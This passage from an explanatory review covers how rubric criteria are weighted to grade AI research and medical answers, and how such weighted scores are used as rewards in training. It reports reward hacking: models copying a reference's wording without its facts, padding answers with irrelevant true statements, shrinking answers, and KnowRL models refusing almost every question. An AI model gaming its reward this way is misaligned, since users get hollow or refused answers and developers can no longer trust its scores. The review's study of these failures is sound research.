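|---|---|---|---|---|---|
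| Factual accuracy | 2,048 | 52.1 | 20.1 / 0.4 | −500 to +20 | 38.65 |
| Breadth and depth | 855 | 21.7 | 7.5 / 1.1 | −100 to +10 | 16.58 |
| Presentation | 556 | 14.1 | 3.8 / 1.8 | −50 to +20 | 12.53 |
| Citations | 475 | 12.1 | 3.9 / 0.9 | −150 to +10 | 5.24 |

A section's share of the criteria can differ from its share of the points because the weights vary, but the last column sets limits on the share of points. The system earned 73 of every 100 positive points and missed 27, so factual criteria must carry between 38.65 of the 100 points, if none of the missed points were factual, and 65.65, if all of them were.

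The factual section mostly measures coverage. Nearly all of its criteria award points for stating a particular fact correctly, and an answer earns nothing for a fact that it gets wrong or leaves out. As with K-QA's lists, an answer usually loses no points for an invented claim on another subject. Avoiding hallucination therefore has much less than half of the weight, even though half of the criteria may concern factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues' system lost only 2.01 points to penalties, and 1.76 of those were for faults of presentation.

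*DRACO*'s weights did not change the overall ranking of the seven systems tested. Zhong and colleagues also calculated a pass rate that counts every criterion equally, and it gave the same order as the weighted score. The weights matter more in medicine, where the penalties are largest. Two versions of Perplexity's system tie there on the pass rate, at 79.2%, but score 80.5% and 73.6% with weights. That comparison is based on only six tasks.

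The weight given to each section can also decide which system wins when scores are close. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Gemini Deep Research overall by 59.8% to 59.0%. It leads on factual accuracy and citations but trails on breadth and, by 13 points, on presentation. Giving the four sections equal weight would put Gemini ahead by 63.4% to 61.3%.

### Estimating weights from comparisons

Expert weights are expensive, so many evaluators count every criterion equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) gives two examples of what can go wrong. In one, an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct answer because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In the other, an answer recommending longer hours gets credit for its recommendation under three overlapping criteria, so it beats a more informative answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks.

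Asking a model to assign all the weights at once is an obvious alternative, but Yang and colleagues expected such judgements to be unreliable. Their method asks for simpler ones:

1. Show a model the question and the full rubric, but no answers, and ask which of two criteria is more important.
2. Repeat the comparison with the two criteria in the opposite order. If the verdicts disagree, treat the pair as a tie.
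3. Record the more important criterion as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. For a tie, record 1.
4. Once every pair has a value, find the weights whose ratios best fit all the values.
5. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, show the model its earlier verdicts and reasons and have it compare every pair again. Keep the new set only if it is more consistent.

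For step 4, let aᵢⱼ be the recorded importance of criterion i relative to criterion j. These values form a matrix A, and the weights w are its principal eigenvector:

> A w = λ w, where λ is the largest eigenvalue

With K criteria, λ equals K if the comparisons are perfectly consistent and is larger if they aren't. Yang and colleagues measure inconsistency as (λ − K) ÷ (K − 1), divided by the average of the same quantity for random comparisons.

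Suppose the model ranks factuality above coverage and coverage above clarity. At α = 2, the weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and answer B beats A by 0.812 to 0.805. At α = 3, they are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and A wins by 0.833 to 0.815. The model ranks the criteria, but the researchers choose α, which determines how much the ranking affects the weights.

The method reduces the influence of many minor criteria but does not remove it. When a rubric has one essential criterion and several equally minor ones, the essential one gets α times the weight of each minor one. At α = 2, a heading and a friendly closing together still count as much as naming the right capital. Overlapping criteria are also a problem, because the model can rate duplicates as equally important, and each then keeps its full weight.

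Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of answer pairs with known labels. All methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts on whether each answer met them, so only the weights differed. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with a tie counting as half:

| Test set | What it tests | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly | Weights from comparisons |
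|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | Hard cases with misleading surface features | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | Human preferences between research answers | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | Subtle differences in content | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | Subtle differences between chat answers | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
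| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Following exact instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

The gains over equal weights range from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report the largest as 5.79%, relative to the score with equal weights. The method beat seven other ways of setting weights on every test set, though by only 0.2 points in two cases. When other models judged whether answers met the criteria, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.6.

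The improvement seems to come from comparing pairs one at a time. When the model compared all the pairs in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Yang and colleagues selected α separately for each test set, which may have inflated the results. But average accuracy hardly changed with α once it was at least 2, so the close contest between A and B is probably not typical.

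Each pair of criteria needs two requests, so a rubric with K criteria needs K × (K − 1). That is 650 requests for a typical *ResearchRubrics* question with 26 criteria and 1,482 for a *DRACO* task with 39. The weights can't be negative, so the method doesn't set penalties. Yang and colleagues also warn that in fields such as healthcare, the model may not know enough to judge which criteria are important.

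### Whether human preference is the right target

Yang and colleagues define good weights as those that rank answers "consistently with human preference". The gain was 2.9 points on ResearchQA, which tests this most directly, and 2.1 points on JudgeBench. JudgeBench's labels reflect correctness rather than preference, so its result is better evidence that the weights help identify accurate answers.

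Agreement with people's preferences is a poor target when they miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did. A commentary on *DRACO* from Harvard D3, a business research institute, makes the related point that AI systems do best at polished, well-structured output, where non-specialists find errors hardest to detect.

Suppose people would give factuality, coverage and clarity weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if they saw every error, but they notice only one error in five. Factuality would then affect their choices about a fifth as much as it should, and weights fitted to those choices would be roughly 0.23, 0.58 and 0.19. With these weights, B would win with 0.84, and A, the answer these people would have chosen if they had seen every error, would come last.

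Yang and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't learn its weights from votes. The model compares criteria in the abstract, so an unnoticed error can't influence it. But choosing α or a weighting method by its agreement with uninformed votes brings some of the problem back.

People's preferences are the best evidence of how much they value coverage or clarity, which no fact-checker can determine. A sensible compromise is to have a checker mark the errors before people choose, so that their choices reflect how much an error matters to them rather than whether they noticed it. If they still preferred the more comprehensive answer, the case for giving coverage more weight would be much stronger.

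### One set of weights or one for each question

Fixed weights make scores comparable across tasks, which is why Han and colleagues apply the same 101 items to all 50 of their tasks. Each item measures either coverage (whether the report contains the required parts) or quality (how well it handles them). If a system does badly on one item across many tasks, its developers know what to fix. Fixed weights are also harder to adjust in favour of a particular answer.

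Coverage hardly matters when someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol, but it is most of the task when they ask for every drug that interacts with warfarin. Setting separate weights for each question can account for this, but it makes scores harder to compare across questions. A score of 70% may mean one missing core fact on one question and several missing details on another.

Han and colleagues combine the two approaches by keeping the items fixed and giving the judge expert notes on what each task requires. Across 45 reports, adding the notes raised the average correlation between the judges' scores and experts' ratings from 0.64 to 0.73. Replacing broad dimensions with detailed items had not raised it. The notes add knowledge without changing any weights, so this is evidence for tailoring a rubric's content to the question, but not for tailoring its weights.

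One reasonable arrangement is to fix the share of points for factuality, coverage and clarity for each type of use, and let experts divide each share question by question. GAMUT's three tiers do something similar for importance. People should set the weights before seeing the answers, because afterwards they could choose weights that make almost any answer with a distinctive strength win.

In medicine, the patient bears the harm, so the patient's interests should come first. Clinicians can better estimate how likely and serious a harm is, so they should set the penalties and gates. Patients can judge how much detail and explanation they want. The penalties should also cover dangerous omissions, such as leaving out the three-day rule for Saxenda.

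The right weights depend on the stage of research. A scientist looking for ideas may want broad coverage and can check the promising leads, while a reader of the finished review relies on its claims. The people setting the weights should also represent more than one side of an open debate. *DeepResearch RewardBench* describes a *ResearcherBench* question comparing two ways of training models, reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and distillation, which copies a stronger model. The rubric gave its highest weight, 3 points, to explaining why distillation outperforms reinforcement learning. Two reports that emphasised opposite sides received scores 0.333 apart, and three model judges all preferred the lower-scoring one. *DeepResearch RewardBench* counts this as the judges' mistake, but the weight could also have made one expert's opinion a requirement.

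Subject knowledge matters when setting weights. Sharma and colleagues' experts had strong science or engineering backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but were not specialists in each question's field. That level of knowledge seems adequate for questions about planning a holiday, but less so for questions that involve assessing medical evidence.

In casual use, people can reasonably choose their own weights, and someone who wants a quick, readable summary may prefer answer C. The company running the chatbot benefits when users return, so it may give pleasant prose more weight than users would if they knew about the errors. Offering a choice between brief and thorough answers would let users set that part of the weighting themselves, while a gate for dangerous errors would apply whatever they chose.

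## What happens when models are trained on weighted scores

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the rule gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Small flaws in the rule matter more in training than on a benchmark. Padding that adds a few points may not change an answer's rank, but a model trained on thousands of such scores can learn to pad every answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward should measure.

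### OLAPH

OLAPH, the 2024 method from Jeong and colleagues, was an early attempt to train medical models on comprehensiveness and hallucination. It requires a reference answer for every question. Experts had answered only 967 of the 4,948 patient questions in its dataset, MedLFQA, so GPT-4 wrote the other 3,981 answers. GPT-4 also split answers into must-have and nice-to-have statements, except where K-QA's doctors had already done so.

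Jeong and colleagues justify this with their pairwise comparison, in which three medical experts judged that GPT-4 reasoned better and omitted less than K-QA's doctors. The paper reports agreement of 98–99%, but it counts the experts as agreeing whenever two of the three chose the same option. With three options (either answer or a tie), experts choosing at random would agree by that measure 78% of the time.

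Training starts by teaching the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers. Each later round then has four steps:

1. The model writes six answers to each question, one by always choosing the likeliest next word and five with some randomness.
2. A formula scores each answer against the reference.
3. Answers above a threshold of 200 become "preferred" and the rest "rejected".
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

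The formula is a weighted sum:

> score = α₁ × word overlap + α₂ × semantic similarity + α₃ × (comprehensiveness − hallucination)

The word overlap term is the sum of three versions of ROUGE, which counts words and phrases that the answer shares with the reference. The semantic similarity term is the sum of two scores from models that compare meaning. The last term, which Jeong and colleagues call factuality, uses K-QA's comprehensiveness formula and the percentage of listed statements that the answer contradicts.

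These terms have equal weights but not equal influence, because their ranges differ. Word overlap runs from 0 to 300, semantic similarity goes up to 200, and factuality runs from −100 to 100. The fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass during training. Before the first DPO round, BioMistral 7B, a small medical model, averaged 135 points on word overlap and semantic similarity combined, so a typical answer needed a factuality score of 65 to count as preferred. After two rounds the average was 168, and a typical answer needed only 32.

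Jeong and colleagues varied the factuality weight, α₃, while keeping the other two at 1. These are BioMistral's results on K-QA's 201 questions with doctors' answers:

| Factuality weight | Factuality, round 1 | Factuality, round 2 | Word overlap, round 1 | Word overlap, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 51.2 |
| 0.2 | 51.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.4 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 35.2 | 52.1 |
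| 0.6 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 36.1 | 52.3 |
| 0.8 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 36.3 | 52.4 |
| 1.0 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 36.9 | 55.7 |

With no weight on factuality, two rounds of training more than doubled word overlap, from 22.3 to 51.2, but left factuality unchanged. A model can evidently learn to imitate the reference's wording without learning to include its facts. Raising the weight on factuality improved it greatly without reducing word overlap, which isn't surprising because every term in the score compares the answer with the same reference.

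The threshold may explain part of the effect. If it stayed at 200 throughout, few answers could have reached it when the factuality weight was 0, so the model would have had fewer examples to learn from.

The levels in this table are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. BioMistral's factuality after one round is 81.2 in this table but 51.1 in the main results, on the same questions. The sweep's averaging of six sampled answers per question is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. The difference affects the paper's claim that small models can match experts. GPT-4o scored 85.9 on these questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.5, so BioMistral is close to GPT-4o by this table and to GPT-3.5 Turbo by the main results.

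### High scores for bad answers

Some of the answers printed by Jeong and colleagues contain errors that the factuality score doesn't reflect. After two rounds, BioMistral wrote that the antidepressant Lexapro works through "increases in the level of shrill in the brain" and that drugs of this type prevent the breakdown of serotonin, when they actually block its reabsorption. The answer's factuality score was 88.92.

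Another patient asked whether it was safe to take two allergy drugs, hydroxyzine and Zyrtec, together. A different model's answer scored a perfect 100 although it never mentioned Zyrtec or addressed the combination. It misspelled hydroxyzine as "Hydrozyzime", "hydrozyine" and "hydrozide", and it garbled the names of several drugs that patients shouldn't take with hydroxyzine. Many drugs have similar names, so a misspelling could lead a patient to the wrong one.

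As with K-QA's own scores, errors outside the list don't lower the score, and the checker, BioBERT, can also give credit by mistake. Before OLAPH training, BioMistral answered the Lexapro question with a rambling story about someone's father, and the answer still scored 44.2.

Training did improve both models' answers in other ways, since the later answers at least describe the drugs. Jeong and colleagues also found that FActScore rose over the rounds, although it was not part of the training score.

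### Separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness

A year before OLAPH, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual single preference score with three rewards. Annotators marked the irrelevant parts, unsupported sentences and missing information in answers based on supplied passages. The researchers then trained a separate small model to detect each kind of fault. The relevance model scores each part of a sentence, the factuality model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer.

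They trained a language model with all three rewards and then left out one at a time:

| Rewards used | Relevant parts (%) | Supported sentences (%) | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.12 | 94 |

The model copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance reward. Removing the factuality reward instead led to short answers that did not use the passages and contained made-up information. Changing a weight had a similar but milder effect. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened answers from 75 to 110 and made them more complete, but a smaller share of the text was relevant.

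Factuality improved along with length here, which is unusual. The model had the passages in its input, so it could add true sentences with little risk of error by copying more of them. The reward also sums sentence scores instead of averaging them. With a factuality weight of 0.5 and a score of +1 or −1 per sentence, an extra sentence with an 80% chance of passing adds 0.3 to the expected reward.

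The scores in the table come from the same three models that supplied the rewards, so they partly measure how well the language model learned to get high scores from those models. Human annotators also compared its answers with those of a model trained on overall preferences. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they rated its answers better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 questions.

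### Rewards for precision alone

A precision reward can be proportional or all-or-nothing. A proportional reward is the share of claims that are supported, while an all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. The expected proportional reward is then 0.95 for any number of claims, so the model gains only by dropping its more doubtful claims. The expected all-or-nothing reward is 0.36 for 20 claims, 0.60 for ten and 0.95 for one, so the model gains by dropping almost any claim.

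Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) used the proportional form in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They first had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose by 11 points, but the average number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, presumably because the most precise answers tended to be shorter.

They then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

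> reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six test sets, with win rates against the original model:

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
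|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The precision reward alone did not reduce the number of correct claims here. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator. Amatya and colleagues point out that it makes the first term favour longer answers of equal precision. An answer with a single claim that is correct scores 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all correct, scores 0.9.

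The model learned a different shortcut, adding true statements that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well made this worse, and the win rate fell to 36.9%. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% with little loss of precision.

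All-or-nothing rewards have led to shorter answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward whose claim term is 1 only if the reference material supports every claim. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested what such a rule does by itself in an August 2026 follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained two small models on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document to answer from. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a list of required and optional points for each prompt.

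Five rewards used different combinations of these scores:

- G is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise.
- C is coverage of the listed points. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional ones count only once the answer includes all the required ones.
- R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.
- F is the number of supported sentences.

The results below are averages over two judges on FACTS Grounding, the benchmark in which models answer from a supplied document. "Grounded" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentences.

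| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounded / coverage (%) | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: grounded / coverage (%) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.7 / 60.3 | 9.5 | 36.7 / 62.2 | 18.4 |
| G | 81.3 / 42.9 | 4.6 | 76.0 / 42.2 | 7.4 |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1R | 70.7 / 55.1 | 8.9 | 64.6 / 32.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 61.0 / 72.5 | 13.8 | 78.4 / 73.3 | 16.5 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 58.0 / 75.5 | 15.4 | 76.7 / 69.8 | 13.7 |
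| C | 25.1 / 85.1 | 28.4 | 28.9 / 85.8 | 32.2 |

Rewarding only grounding roughly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but it also cut the number of claims by more than half and lowered coverage by 17 to 20 points. The effect would probably have been larger if Wang and colleagues had not added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. They added it because the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs.

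Qwen's average coverage across their four benchmarks fell from 45.9% to 33.4%, which overstates the damage. About 70% of that fall comes from biographies written without a source text, where every trained version scored below 5%, even the one trained only on coverage.

Despite the paper's title, Wang and colleagues report no refusal rate, so their results show that answers became thinner but not that models refused more often. KnowRL, one of five factuality-training methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, provides better evidence on refusals. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. The released KnowRL model declined most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and several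 of the retraining runs ended with the model refusing almost every time.

FAITH, another of the five, uses short reference answers for training, and it made long answers much shorter. When asked for biographies, the retrained model made an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the original. Its precision was the highest of any model in the comparison, at 37.4%, but its recall was 1.9%.

### Rewards for coverage alone

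Rewarding only coverage has the opposite effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it tripled the number of claims Qwen made on FACTS Grounding and raised coverage to 85%, but three-quarters of the answers contained at least one unsupported sentence. Part of this fall in grounding is due to length, because a longer answer has more sentences that could be unsupported.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on more than 12,000 medical questions, each with a weighted list of criteria, and rewarded the share of the total weight that the answer earned. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and answers became almost four times as long. GPT-5.4 preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons.

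This result was likely because about 90% of the criteria in the source dataset reward something an answer contains, and fewer than 9% concern something it should leave out. Ryu and colleagues tried adding two general criteria to every list: that the answer be factually correct and that every part of it be necessary. This barely helped, probably because two criteria carry little weight in a long list. Precision reached 27.6% and the win rate 4.3%.

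### Rewards for both

A developer who wants to reward both has to decide how to combine them. Ryu and colleagues use a weighted version of the harmonic mean:

> reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Recall is coverage of the criteria, and a β above 1 gives it more weight than precision. At β = 1, an answer with 90% precision and 10% recall gets only 0.18 from this formula, compared with 0.50 from a plain average, so a model can't make up for an incomplete answer by being accurate.

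To decide which sentences are necessary, they give each criterion one credit and split it among the sentences that address it. If three sentences repeat the three-day rule for Saxenda, each gets a third of a credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its credits from all the criteria reach a threshold set by the model judge. On the medical questions, the different ways of combining precision and recall gave these results:

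| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 |
| Recall only | 35.7 | 25.5 |
| Plain average | 26.2 | 55.3 |
| Formula with β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| Formula with β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
| Formula with β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 |

At β = 1.25, the model covered as much as the one trained only on recall, with nearly twice the precision. At β = 1, its answers were less than half as long as those of the recall-only model, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's 68% of the time. A language model also scored correctness during training, apparently without web search, so it may have marked convincing falsehoods as correct.

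*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a method from Baidu, limits the required facts to ones the model already knows. Before training, the original model answers each question eight times. The researchers check its claims against Wikipedia and make a list of the important ones that have support. They also train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true, which saves searching for evidence during training. The main part of the reward is:

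> reward = κ × list recall + γ × list precision + μ × truthfulness

List recall is the share of listed facts that the answer states correctly. List precision is the number of listed facts the answer states correctly, divided by the number it either states correctly or contradicts. Truthfulness is the average estimated truth of all the answer's claims, including those not on the list. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format, and penalise excessive length.

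The researchers varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B. The table has the results for LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, with recall counted as the number of correct claims up to a target of 32:

| κ / γ / μ | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.1 | 43.5 |
| ⅓ / ⅔ / 0 | 67.8 | 42.4 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 69.5 | 49.0 |
| ¼ / ¼ / ½ | 68.1 | 55.2 |
| 0 / ⅓ / ⅔ | 43.4 | 67.9 |
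| 0 / 0 / 1 | 36.9 | 72.4 |

Raising the truthfulness weight from 0 to ½ added 13 points of precision without reducing recall. When the researchers removed the recall term, precision rose by another 13 points and recall fell by 25. On LongFact, the model trained only on truthfulness won 36.8% of comparisons with the original model, while the one trained with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ won 94.6%.

A list drawn from the model's own answers doesn't push the model to guess at facts it doesn't know. But like other lists written by models, it can miss facts, so training won't teach the model to include a fact that all eight answers omit. The Baidu researchers accept this limit because they want the model to express what it has already learned rather than acquire new facts.

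### Whether combined rewards remove the trade-off

Combined rewards can improve precision and coverage together. In the tables above, both measures improve over the original model with Ryu and colleagues' best setting, the best Baidu setting, and both of Wang and colleagues' rewards that include G and C. Both can improve because the original models make false claims they could have left out and omit facts they could have stated correctly.

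After those easy gains, developers usually have to choose between the criteria. In Ryu and colleagues' results, moving from a plain average to β = 1.25 raises recall by 9.6 points and lowers precision by 6.3. Raising β to 2 makes both slightly worse, so giving one criterion more weight doesn't always improve it.

The same choice is less visible in Chen and colleagues' results. With the relevance term in place, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered precision by only about one point. But supported claims rose from 29.0 to 44.2 per answer and unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0, both increases of over 50%.

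Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek model is a partial exception. On FACTS Grounding, the reward that gave half its weight to coverage produced slightly more grounded answers than the reward for grounding alone, with 31 points more coverage. Qwen lost 20 points of grounding for a similar gain, and the DeepSeek model lost about six on LongFact. How much grounding is lost by rewarding coverage therefore depends on the model and the task, and the loss may be smallest when the model can read the facts in a document.

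Grounding rewards can also affect writing that has no facts to check. A judge preferred Qwen's creative writing to a fixed competitor's 20.8% of the time before training. Training on grounding alone lowered that to 10.8%, while training on a combined reward for grounding, coverage and relevance raised it to 29.2%.

The size of the gains from training on factuality is less certain. Amatya and colleagues tested five methods, including Chen and colleagues', and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained the same model with each method, none improved it substantially. Their run of Chen and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, but correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. They used only a tenth of the original training steps and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so the full method may well do better.

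Their results also suggest caution about small improvements. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and it changed their ranking. Ryu and colleagues' gain over the coverage-only reward is harder to dismiss, because it was large and a different model judged the final answers. The gain also carried over to a separate benchmark, HealthBench, where the judge was given no criteria for comparing answers. It chose the answers of the model trained at β = 1 over the original model's 74.1% of the time, while the model trained on coverage alone beat the original 7.1% of the time.
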